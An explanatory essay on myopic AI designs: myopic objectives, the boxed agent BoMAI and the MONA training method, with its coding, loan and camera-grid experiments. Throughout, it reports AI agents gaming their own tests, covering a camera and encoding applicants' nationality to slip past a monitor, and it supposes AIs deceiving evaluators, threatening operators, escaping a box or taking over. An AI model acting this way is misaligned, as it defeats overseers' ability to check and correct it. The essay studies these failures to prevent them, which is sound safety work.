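# Why myopic AI designs reduce misalignment risk but leave misuse risk untouched

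## What myopic AI, misalignment and misuse mean

A myopic AI is one whose goal extends no further than the answer it is giving or the short task it is doing. "Myopic" is the medical term for short-sighted. Such systems interest safety researchers because many of the outcomes they most fear depend on an AI that cares about what happens later. For example, an AI that hides its aims during testing so that it can pursue them after release gives up something now for something later. A myopic AI has no reason to make that trade. Myopia does not limit what people do with the system, however, because they bring long-range goals of their own.

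Suppose a capable question-answering system knows a great deal about computer security. A hospital's network administrator asks it how an intruder could get from a receptionist's computer to the patient records, and uses the answer to close the gaps. An extortionist asks the same question in the same words and uses the answer to break into a different hospital. The system did the same thing both times. Its goal was complete once it had answered, and did not include harming either hospital. An auditor who inspected that goal could not tell which hospital would be attacked.

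In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a system much like this one, called "Scientist AI". It would estimate how probable an answer to a question is, and would have no lasting goals of its own. They consider it much safer than an AI agent, which acts by itself to reach a goal, but warn that a user could still use it to design bioweapons or write propaganda to influence an election.

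### Three senses of "myopic"

Writers on AI use the word for at least three different properties, and a system can have one of them without the rest.

A *myopic objective* is a goal that counts only results within the present step or episode. An episode is a stretch of actions that share one reward, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's exchange with a user. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which pressing a button earns the system 1 point in this episode but loses it 10 in the next. A system that adds up points across episodes leaves the button alone, while one with a myopic objective should press it. Some designs aim for this kind of indifference to later results from the start. For example, the algorithm in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) is, in the limit, indifferent to gaining power in the outside world.

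*Myopic training* describes how developers made the system, whatever goal it ended up with. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and the training procedure strengthens the ones that earn reward. Normally an action also gets credit for rewards that come later. If r₀ is the reward for the action itself, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow, training scores the action by

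r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later adds 7.29 to the action's score. With γ at 0 it adds nothing, and the action stands or falls on what it earns at once. That is myopic training in its strictest form, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine with an overseer's advance judgement of how useful each action will be.

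*Short-horizon competence* is a limit on ability. The system can do only short tasks, perhaps because it loses track of the task or cannot plan far enough ahead. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to make an AI agent less dangerous, along with narrowing its knowledge and restricting its actions. A system with this limit could not run a year-long scheme for itself or for a criminal, whereas a myopic objective does not guarantee that.

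Writers use "myopia" in different senses. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), uses "value myopia" for placing no value on future rewards and "cognitive myopia" for not considering the future at all, which would probably make a system much less capable. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses the word for a defect in how developers train chatbots. They rely on people's judgements of single responses, and so miss effects that build up over months or years of use. Yet some safety researchers recommend a similar practice, judging each response by itself, as a safeguard.

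Myopic training does not guarantee a myopic objective. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. The model might learn exactly that goal, or it might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, since a model with that goal could also do well in ten-minute trials and nothing that happens after ten minutes affects the training. The length of an episode can also be hard to establish. Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode from the unit over which training actually pressures the model to optimise, and warns that people easily confuse the two.

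Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, so each prediction looks like a separate episode. But the model reuses its earlier internal calculations when it makes later predictions, so training shapes those calculations to help with the later predictions too. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes an informal attempt to prevent this, in which researchers at the company Conjecture trained four modified models and four ordinary ones. The change reduced performance only a little in the smallest model, which had 117 million parameters, and by more as the models grew towards 1.5 billion. The researchers gave no detailed figures, so this is only weak evidence that stricter myopia reduces performance more in larger models.

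Much of the argument about misuse depends on the fact that a myopically trained system with a myopic objective may still be good at long tasks. Choosing the best next move in chess requires working out how the opponent will reply several moves later, so even a system scored only on its next move gains from thinking ahead. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs.

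Carlsmith takes the point much further with a thought experiment. Someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. An AI can work out how, but it cares only about the reward this person gives it for its next suggestion, and it is not powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise a good next step when they see one, the AI's best way to earn its reward may be to suggest steps that actually lead to the billion. When circumstances change, the person asks again, and the AI never needs a goal for next year.

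Carlsmith presents this as a hopeful way to get long-range work out of an AI without giving it long-range goals. But the arrangement needs only a user who can tell good steps from bad ones, so it would also work for a user with a criminal aim, unless something else stopped the AI from helping.

### Misalignment, misuse and the neighbouring risks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shah, Irpan and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide its risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, based partly on who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defending against a hostile person takes different measures from defending against a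 hostile machine.

They define *misuse* as a user intentionally having the AI cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. Read literally, this leaves out a developer or government that does harm with its own model, which is a large omission. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes how the people in control of a very powerful and obedient AI could use it to subjugate everyone else. Misuse risk is better understood as the risk of harm from anyone deliberately directing an AI to a harmful end.

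Shah and colleagues define *misalignment* as harm that an AI system causes knowingly and against the developer's intent. Their example is an AI that gives confident answers that stand up to human checking, although the AI knows they are wrong. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include any cause of the harm that lies in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict, even if the system could never put it into words. A loan-scoring model with a learned bias against a minority therefore counts, and so does a chatbot that agrees with its users because agreement earned good ratings.

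Neither of those systems has a long-range plan. Shah and colleagues treat them separately from systems that pursue an undesired goal over a long horizon, which they think are harder to address and could cause severe harm. Myopic design is meant to prevent the long-horizon cases. Misalignment risk is the risk of harm from an AI pursuing ends that its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it plans far ahead.

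Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Designers and users can want different things. For example, an AI that helps the extortionist does what its user wants but its developer presumably forbids. The person or group whose instructions an AI follows is its *principal*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a malicious principal needs an AI that is aligned with them to some degree, because nobody can carry out a plan through a system they cannot direct.

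A *mistake* is a short sequence of outputs that causes harm the AI did not know it would cause. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, causing an outage. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already works well against them. Myopia does nothing to prevent mistakes. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a hypothetical system that myopically imitates people. It sees someone buying paperclips, wrongly concludes that people generally try to acquire paperclips, and starts converting the universe into them.

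*Careless use* is harm caused by people who mean no harm but rely on an AI, or deploy it, without due care. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats overreliance on AI agents for complex, high-stakes tasks as a risk alongside malicious use. Careless use often ends in a mistake, as it would if the grid operator had never checked whether the AI could see the maintenance records. But a company can also be careless with a misaligned system, by giving it access it should not have.

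*Structural risk* covers harm that arises from competition or from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. Nobody intended the harm, and fixing any one person, organisation or system would not have prevented it. One example from Shah and colleagues is a world in which AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities and humanity gradually loses control.

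Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Researchers dispute how useful the division is.

### Goal, ability and persistence

A person or AI that sets out to cause a catastrophe needs a harmful goal, the ability to carry it out, and persistence. Persistence means holding one goal across many steps, remembering progress and choosing what to do next. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a longer list for AI systems that act by themselves: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence. They warn against reading it as a checklist, because a single brief action can have lasting consequences. For example, someone who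 already has a finished weapon needs little persistence to use it. But acquiring the weapon is likely to take many steps, and those steps are also part of causing a deliberate catastrophe.

A capable AI with a misaligned long-range goal could supply the goal, the persistence and the ability to cause harm by itself. A myopic objective removes the long-range goal and the AI's own reason to persist, since nothing beyond the episode counts, but it leaves the ability unchanged. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy of AI risks, lists cyber-offence, persuasion and weapons acquisition among the capabilities that could cause mass harm, and attributes that harm to human users and system failures as well as to misaligned AI.

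A person can supply the goal by stating it. Persistence takes more effort, but ordinary software outside the model can provide much of it, including memory, scheduled execution and multi-step workflows, which Sienicki and Sienicki count among its sources. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could add both a goal and persistence to the Scientist AI they propose. A program repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and includes new observations in the next question. The program and the Scientist AI together form an agent, even though the Scientist AI still only answers questions.

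Bengio and colleagues rest much of their case for safety on the AI having no goals. They argue that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state in which to keep track of it, and that a system without goals avoids most of the ways humans could lose control of it. In the arrangement with the outside program, however, the user's software holds that state. Removing the AI's goals does not block harmful answers, so they propose an extra safeguard that uses the Scientist AI a second time to estimate the probability that a question or answer will lead to harm, and blocks the answer if that probability is above a set threshold.

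Carlsmith cautions against concluding that a myopic system is therefore as bad as one with long-range goals. Many powerful things, including a fully aligned AI, become dangerous in the wrong arrangement, which is a different problem from an AI having dangerous aims of its own. The extortionist's question-answering system is a dangerous tool, but it is not working against the extortionist.

The value of myopic design therefore depends on how much of the catastrophic risk that experts attribute to AI comes from the motives of AI systems, and how much comes from what people do with them. Even a design that reliably removed those motives would leave most of the danger in place if people's use of AI accounts for most of the risk. Advocates of myopia may also overstate its benefit, either by expecting it to remove more misaligned motives than it does or by treating a fall in misalignment risk as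 an equal fall in total risk.

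## How short-sighted objectives remove the motive for long-range harm

The argument for myopic objectives is that an AI that gives no weight to later rewards has no reason to give up anything now to get them. The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes this argument precise.

### The ordinary objective and the myopic one

A reinforcement-learning agent moves through a series of states, which are the situations it can be in, such as positions on a chessboard. Its policy, written π, is the rule that picks its actions. If sᵢ is the state at step i, then π(sᵢ) is the action the policy picks there, and r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) is the reward for that action. Ordinary training looks for the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

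r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, π(sᵢ₊₂)) + … + γⁿ⁻ⁱ r(sₙ, π(sₙ))]

Here n is the last step of the episode and γ is again the discount factor. E stands for the expected value, an average over the ways the later steps might go, weighted by how likely each one is. Myopic training, with γ at 0, keeps only the first term:

r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

The bracketed part teaches an agent to prepare for later gains. Suppose that covering a security camera earns no points immediately but lets the agent collect 10 points two steps later. Ordinary training gives some credit for those points to the act of covering the camera, so the agent learns to do it, whereas myopic training gives that act no credit. The agent may still be able to work out that covering the camera would lead to more points, but its objective does not count points from later steps.

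*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a test in which pressing a button gains the agent 1 point now but loses it 10 in the next episode. If each episode counts as one step and the agent wants only reward, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, where γ is the discount factor, and not pressing is worth 0. The agent therefore presses, as a myopic agent would, only if γ is below 0.1. Pressing is worth −8 when γ is 0.9 and +0.5 when γ is 0.05.

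The essay compares the test to the marshmallow experiment, which measures whether a child will forgo a treat now to get more later. An AI that hides its aims until its release makes the same kind of trade, so leaving the button alone stands for deception. The essay therefore aims for an agent that reliably presses the button, even though pressing looks like the foolish choice.

The threshold of 0.1 comes from the numbers in the example. If pressing earned *a* now and lost *b* later, the agent would press only if γ were below *a*/*b*. An AI that expected a million times more from its release than honesty was worth to it today would still have reason to wait at a γ of one in 100,000. Only a γ of exactly zero rules out the trade whatever the stakes. A fixed cut-off does the same for anything beyond it, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of training that counts rewards for a set number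 of steps and ignores all later ones. (Even at zero, an agent might leave the button alone for less obvious reasons, such as doubt about which episode it is in.)

### A boxed agent with no use for outside power

A capable agent that maximises reward over a long future has a strong reason to seize power. If people control its reward, it can get more by taking that control from them and stopping anyone from interfering than by doing its task. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* introduces an agent without that reason, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

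BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the reward of the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

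Suppose an episode has 100 steps and at step 40 BoMAI finds a way to trick the operator into releasing a copy of it onto the internet. The operator would have to leave the room to do this, which would end the episode, and BoMAI would lose any reward it could have earned in the last 60 steps. Even if the copy went on to take over every computer in the world, it could not add to the episode's reward, which became final before the door opened. BoMAI therefore has no incentive to carry out the plan, however capable it is and however accurately it predicts that the plan would work.

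This argument holds only if the room lets no information out while the door is shut, nobody has tampered with the computer, and BoMAI has correctly learned where its reward comes from. BoMAI learns a model of the world from experience, and two models might fit everything it has observed. In one, its reward is the number the operator types. In the other, its reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. The models make the same predictions as long as nobody has interfered with the cell. But under the second, BoMAI might gain by persuading the operator to start something outside the room that would later alter the cell, in which case power outside the room would be useful to it.

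Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter deal with this by making BoMAI favour models that use little memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's starting probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra units make a model 1,024 times less probable. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than tracking one room. They prove that if this holds for every sufficiently accurate model, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only models without such outside influence approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

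Their evidence for this assumption is thin. They point out that among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those built for larger environments used more memory. The proof also assumes that the true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers. This in effect requires BoMAI to simulate the entire world many times over, which they acknowledge no computer could do. The theorem also covers only long-run behavior. For BoMAI's early behavior, they argue informally that it would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there.

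BoMAI would still have reason to make its answers convincing, whether or not they were correct. It might also threaten the operator with some harm outside the room, although Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter think the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. BoMAI can change the outside world only through the operator, once the operator has left the room. The design removes BoMAI's reason to want such changes but does not alter the operator's own motives.

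### Adding an overseer's foresight

Complete short-sightedness would make many systems useless. An outline for a report brings no reward until the report is written, so an agent with a purely myopic objective has no reason to write a good outline. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a way around this called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA).

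In *reward hacking*, an agent gets a high reward through behaviour that its designer would reject if they understood it. A chatbot that agrees with its users to earn good ratings does this in a single step. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, as when an agent first disables a sensor and then does what the sensor was there to detect. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the problem. That fails if the agent's strategy is too subtle for anyone to notice, and MONA is meant for that situation.

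A MONA agent maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + rᴬ(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the action. The second term, rᴬ, is the *non-myopic approval*: an overseer's judgement, made before the outcome is known, of how useful the action will be later. An overseer can read the outline and score it for the report it is likely to lead to. The agent then learns to write good outlines without ever receiving credit for a finished report.

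The agent still learns to do things that help later, but only where the overseer can see why they help. If a bad strategy does not look good to the overseer, the agent does not learn it, even if the overseer does not recognise it as bad.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that its developers train to make money by using a computer. It discovers that it can send people ransomware, and a program that scans outgoing code catches it. Ordinary training with the scanner's verdict as part of the reward could teach the agent to disguise the code. Under MONA, disguising the code earns no extra approval, because an overseer who has never thought about disguises sees no benefit in one. (An overseer who wanted the ransomware to get through would approve of it.)

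### Which future states the agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect on motives as a theorem, using a causal diagram. Arrows run from the agent's action to the resulting state, from that state to its reward, and on to later states and their rewards. The agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising. This means the agent could get more reward by influencing that thing.

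Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises total reward to the end of the episode. A path leads from the present action through every later state to some reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those states. Under MONA, only the present step's reward and approval count. The action still affects later states, but no path leads from them to anything the agent is maximising. By the theorem, the agent has an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces, along with that step's reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

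The proof takes a few lines once the diagram is drawn, and the argument is most likely to fail because the diagram doesn't fit a real system. The diagram describes an agent that wants what its training rewards, but training may not produce such an agent. Under the theorem, the agent still has a reason to influence the approval itself, for example by making a poor action sound sensible to a human rater, but it no longer has a reason to use the current step to prepare to mislead the rater at a later one.

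### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings they built to encourage multi-step reward hacking and make it easy to measure. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same feedback but differed in whether the reward for a later step also counted as credit for an earlier one.

In the coding experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They ran each method ten times, each with a different random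 seed.

Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests for its own programs. After about 500 training steps, when the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and passed with a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a fixed value. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on the researchers' hidden tests. MONA did not reward the test-writing step for the program's later success, so the agent gained nothing by making the test easy. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests, and its program for the sorting problem sorted the list.

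The loan experiment used the same model and five seeds. The agent read an invented application for a $5,000 loan, wrote a summary, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitoring model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. But they built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" answer 100% of the time, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

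The agent from ordinary training scored well above that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to hide the nationality in its summaries. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the stated nationality in each application, which made the agent's score fall sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change made no difference to its score. A hidden message was useful only for the later decision, and under MONA the summary earned no reward from that decision.

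In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent from ordinary training still avoided mentioning nationality and passed it on covertly. The researchers suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. If so, an agent can learn to conceal its reasoning even when nobody penalises it for being open, which makes the result more worrying.

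The third experiment used a four-by-four grid, where longer sequences of actions were easier to study. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step it took. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going into the hole, so the agent was meant to earn the reward for only one box. But the agent could push a box in front of the camera to block its view, then push both boxes into the hole. If delivering one box took 8 steps and the trick took 25, the agent would score 0.92 for the intended behaviour and 1.75 for the trick.

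Here the researchers could vary the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the training counted. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. As they lengthened the horizon, it began to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed at the task, and a somewhat longer horizon helped. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task well but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

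The longest safe planning horizon depends on how many steps the harmful plan takes. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could look further ahead without learning to block it. Developers of a real system would not know the length of the shortest harmful plan, so they would have to guess a safe horizon cautiously. They would also have to guess how large a single step can safely be, because MONA does not protect against a hack that fits inside one step.

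In a further test on the grid, the researchers started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and MONA training removed the habit. The agent knew the trick but stopped using it because blocking the camera was no longer rewarded, which supports their account of why the method works.

These are small experiments, and the researchers chose the tasks because ordinary training was likely to go wrong in them. They also tried a fourth setting, an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion but never settled on it, so MONA had nothing to prevent. The results show that the mechanism works where there is an incentive for long-range harm, but they don't measure how often real training creates one.

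### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing the loan experiment. Instead of judging the summary, they gave it to a separate copy of the model, which training did not alter, and used the score of that copy's loan decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries that steered the copy's decisions by nationality, and the hacking returned despite the myopic training.

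Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the safest end, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This is restrictive, because they can approve only of plans they could carry out. The researchers generally prefer that overseers judge how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Overseers could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on the result, but that brings back some of the danger. Traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a loan summary would bet on a high score, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the trick. At the other end, overseers wait for the real outcome and base their approval on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

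An overseer's judgement can be useful even when it is imperfect. In an online discussion of the method, Farquhar and colleagues considered an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu page, then approve going back and clicking on the booking page. The agent might be a little inefficient, but it would get the table.

Real developers would probably train a model to give most of the approval, since people cannot score millions of actions. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this on the camera grid. Heath first checked the original result against the data Farquhar and colleagues released. Agents from ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. For MONA agents, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. This check confirms what the released data contain, but it did not involve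 rerunning the neural-network training.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails at everything has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The low success rate may also be due more to the short training than to any flaw in the approval.

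*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among several possible defences, as a way to address deception by AI agents, and notes that rewarding only the final result leaves the steps in between unconstrained. Biddulph, who had worked on MONA, later took a different approach with Carroll in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026). They increase a model's reward by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its internal settings. When the model could gain by cheating, the rewritten instructions described in readable language how to cheat. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and kept its legitimate gains. Their method depends on someone reading the instructions and recognising the cheating. MONA doesn't require anyone to recognise the cheating, but it gives up useful strategies along with harmful ones.

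### What the method gives up

The standard example of such a loss comes from a 2016 match of the board game Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, who only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored each move in advance would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have great difficulty finding such a move, if it could find one at all.

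However, MONA does not necessarily limit an agent to its overseer's level. The MONA paper proves that if the approval correctly measures how well a human expert would do from the resulting position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. At every step, it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, which is at least as good as the expert's own choice. With approval based on the best possible play, the agent would play perfectly, but someone would have to supply that approval, and nobody watching AlphaGo could have done so.

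In Go, a baffling move that wins is a good move because the rules define winning exactly. Most real tasks have no such rule. If an agent runs a company in a way that nobody understands and reported profits rise, it may have found a better way to do business or a way to corrupt the accounts. The loan experiment shows the same problem on a small scale, since the MONA agent earned much less reward than the other agent but was the only one that did what the researchers wanted.

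Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss for systems far more capable than people, where a hidden failure could be disastrous. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first, except where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable and the developers do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They warn that ordinary training against a weak monitor leaves behind the bad behaviour the monitor cannot detect, much as a weak antibiotic leaves behind resistant bacteria.

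## Which misalignment risks remain in a myopic system

A myopic system can still mislead people if doing so earns an immediate reward, as when a chatbot flatters its users for good ratings. MONA does not prevent such single-step reward hacking, which was possible in Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment. After writing its tests, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This hack needs no preparation during the test-writing step, so removing credit for later rewards does not discourage it.

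People can usually catch one bad action more easily than a plan spread over many, so developers should make each of an agent's steps no larger than they can judge accurately. A step should also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. For a weak agent, a step might still be a long piece of work, but nobody knows how short it would have to be for an agent far more capable than people. Letting the agent explain an action before the overseer scores it can increase the risk, because the agent gets another chance to make a bad action sound good.

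Some remedies for single-step hacking also bring back the multi-step kind. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed reducing flattery by showing overseers a simulation of what an answer would lead to, so that pleasant but bad advice scores badly. Approval then depends on outcomes, which made hacking return in the loan experiment, where the agent used the tone of its summaries to steer a separate copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and reduce flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools. Developers may not want to wait for those tools, because outcomes give overseers useful information, such as how a customer replied to a sales email.

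### What myopic training leaves open

Even a perfect overseer could not guarantee that the AI ends up with a myopic objective. Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu acknowledge in *Open Problems with Myopia* that it is not even clear what it would mean for an AI's own thinking to be myopic.

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) as questioning the value of their approach. The essay considers an overseer with perfect foresight, who would give each action a score of Q(s, a), the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose action A earns 1 point now and nothing later, while action B earns nothing now and 10 points at the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, A is worth 1 and B is worth 9. Both agents choose B, the ordinary one for the later points and the myopic one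 for the overseer's score. They behave identically, and both do better if they learn to predict long-run effects.

The same problem arises with a fallible overseer. For example, an AI might add features to a company's software and get an immediate score from a manager, who estimates how many customers each feature will attract over the next year. The AI will probably learn to forecast customer numbers. It might do so only to predict the manager's score, or it might come to want more customers. Its scores would be the same either way.

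Defenders of myopic training generally concede this but make a narrower claim. They argue that a small mistake in a reward that accumulates over a long plan can make seizing power the best strategy, whereas an overseer who sees an AI trying to seize power will disapprove. Ngo argues that the overseer may not see it. If overseers approve of whatever seems likely to bring results, they may approve a series of steps that each look sensible but together give the AI far more control than anyone intended. The protection from overseer approval therefore depends on how well people can recognise such a series early enough, and the AI's objective remains uncertain whether or not they do.

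MONA removes one source of long-term motives, but a model can still acquire them in other ways. Carlsmith thinks that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode, even when the training episodes are short. This concern applies to MONA in particular, because non-myopic approval looks like a case of such training: overseers score each action for its later usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that giving a model a stable "character" might lead it to pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

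Hubinger is more hopeful. In a discussion of his essay *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he describes an AI whose only goal is to produce the action that some trusted process would choose. The process might be a person consulting a great many copies of themselves, which would be far too slow to run directly. The AI would have to reason about distant consequences to get the action right, but it would not care whether they came about, so it would have no incentive to deceive anyone.

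The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that work with far-reaching effects, such as designing a microscopic machine that operates for days, requires far-sighted reasoning somewhere in the system. Hubinger agreed, but argued that such reasoning can serve a short-sighted goal. Another commenter pointed out that a faithful imitation of a deceptive process would itself deceive, and Hubinger replied that developers should not imitate such a process. Much of the difficulty then lies in finding a process that is both safe and capable enough. Hubinger also expected that in one training scheme he had considered, a myopic AI would exploit people's approval in unsafe ways, which he thought less bad than deception but still a serious problem.

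### Short-sighted reasons to act patiently

Even if developers succeed in giving an AI a myopic objective, it may still behave as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point now but loses it 10 in the next episode. A myopic agent should press the button, so an agent that doesn't is acting as if it cared about the next episode.

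Now imagine a long series of identical agents, one per episode. If they all press, each gains 1 point from its own press and loses 10 to the press before it, for a total of −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. An agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does might conclude that refraining leaves it 9 points better off, even though it cares only about its own episode. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *superrationality*. (The essay says at one point that such agents might "press the button", but its argument requires them not to.)

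Suppose the agent assigns probability p to its predecessor having made the same choice. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10p, and refraining is worth −10(1 − p). Refraining is better whenever p is above 0.55, so the agent needs only moderate confidence that the choices match.

An agent that considers only what its choice can cause would instead reason that its predecessor has already acted, so pressing adds 1 point whatever the predecessor did. A myopic objective does not determine which way an agent reasons. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore suggests building agents with a "dumb" decision theory that never cooperates with copies of themselves, although one commenter thought this would be about as hard as aligning them. A more optimistic 2026 comment on the essay argues that standard reinforcement learning already pushes reward-seeking agents to betray their copies, provided that developers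 train them in such situations. Selecting whole agents from a population by their performance could have the opposite effect, because groups that cooperate may score better. Nobody has shown that behavior learned in such training would persist in a much more capable system.

An agent can also refrain from pressing the button because it does not know which timestep it is at. In another version of the example, pressing the button earns 1 point but takes 10 from every agent at a timestep later than 1,000. If the agent thinks there is a probability q that it is one of those later agents, the expected value of pressing is 1 − 10q, and it should refrain if q is above 10%. If it is equally likely to be at any of 1,100 timesteps, q is about 9%, so it presses. With 1,200 timesteps, q is about 17%, so it does not press.

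This second argument requires only uncertainty, not an unusual theory of choice. An AI that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use may have a short-sighted reason to deceive if the gain in one case would outweigh the loss in the other. The 2026 comment treats as unresolved the related worry that the AI might suspect it is in a simulation whose creators reward behaviour its developers would not want.

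*Open Problems with Myopia* also points out that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. For example, in each episode, an agent could want only to avoid pressing the button. Hubinger and Xu doubt that training would produce such an odd goal, but because it is possible, knowing that an AI is myopic isn't enough to show that it is safe without also knowing what it wants within the episode.

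### How much fits into an episode

An AI whose objective ends with the episode can still plan far ahead if the episode is long. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examines this in two 2026 essays about "fitness-seekers", AIs whose motives centre on doing well in training and evaluations. The earlier essay, *Fitness-Seekers*, points out that an episode need not match a single conversation. Developers may give one reward for work done across many conversations, or they may reward an AI separately for checking its own work, which makes the checking a separate episode.

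An AI that receives its reward after building one training environment has little chance to overpower humanity before then. If an AI with the same objective treats its entire deployment as one episode, it can take far more actions, and taking over might become a workable way to get a high reward. A very capable AI might even take control to secure a reward that people would have been willing to give it, because it would no longer have to rely on them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* expects this to become a serious danger once AIs could take over easily.

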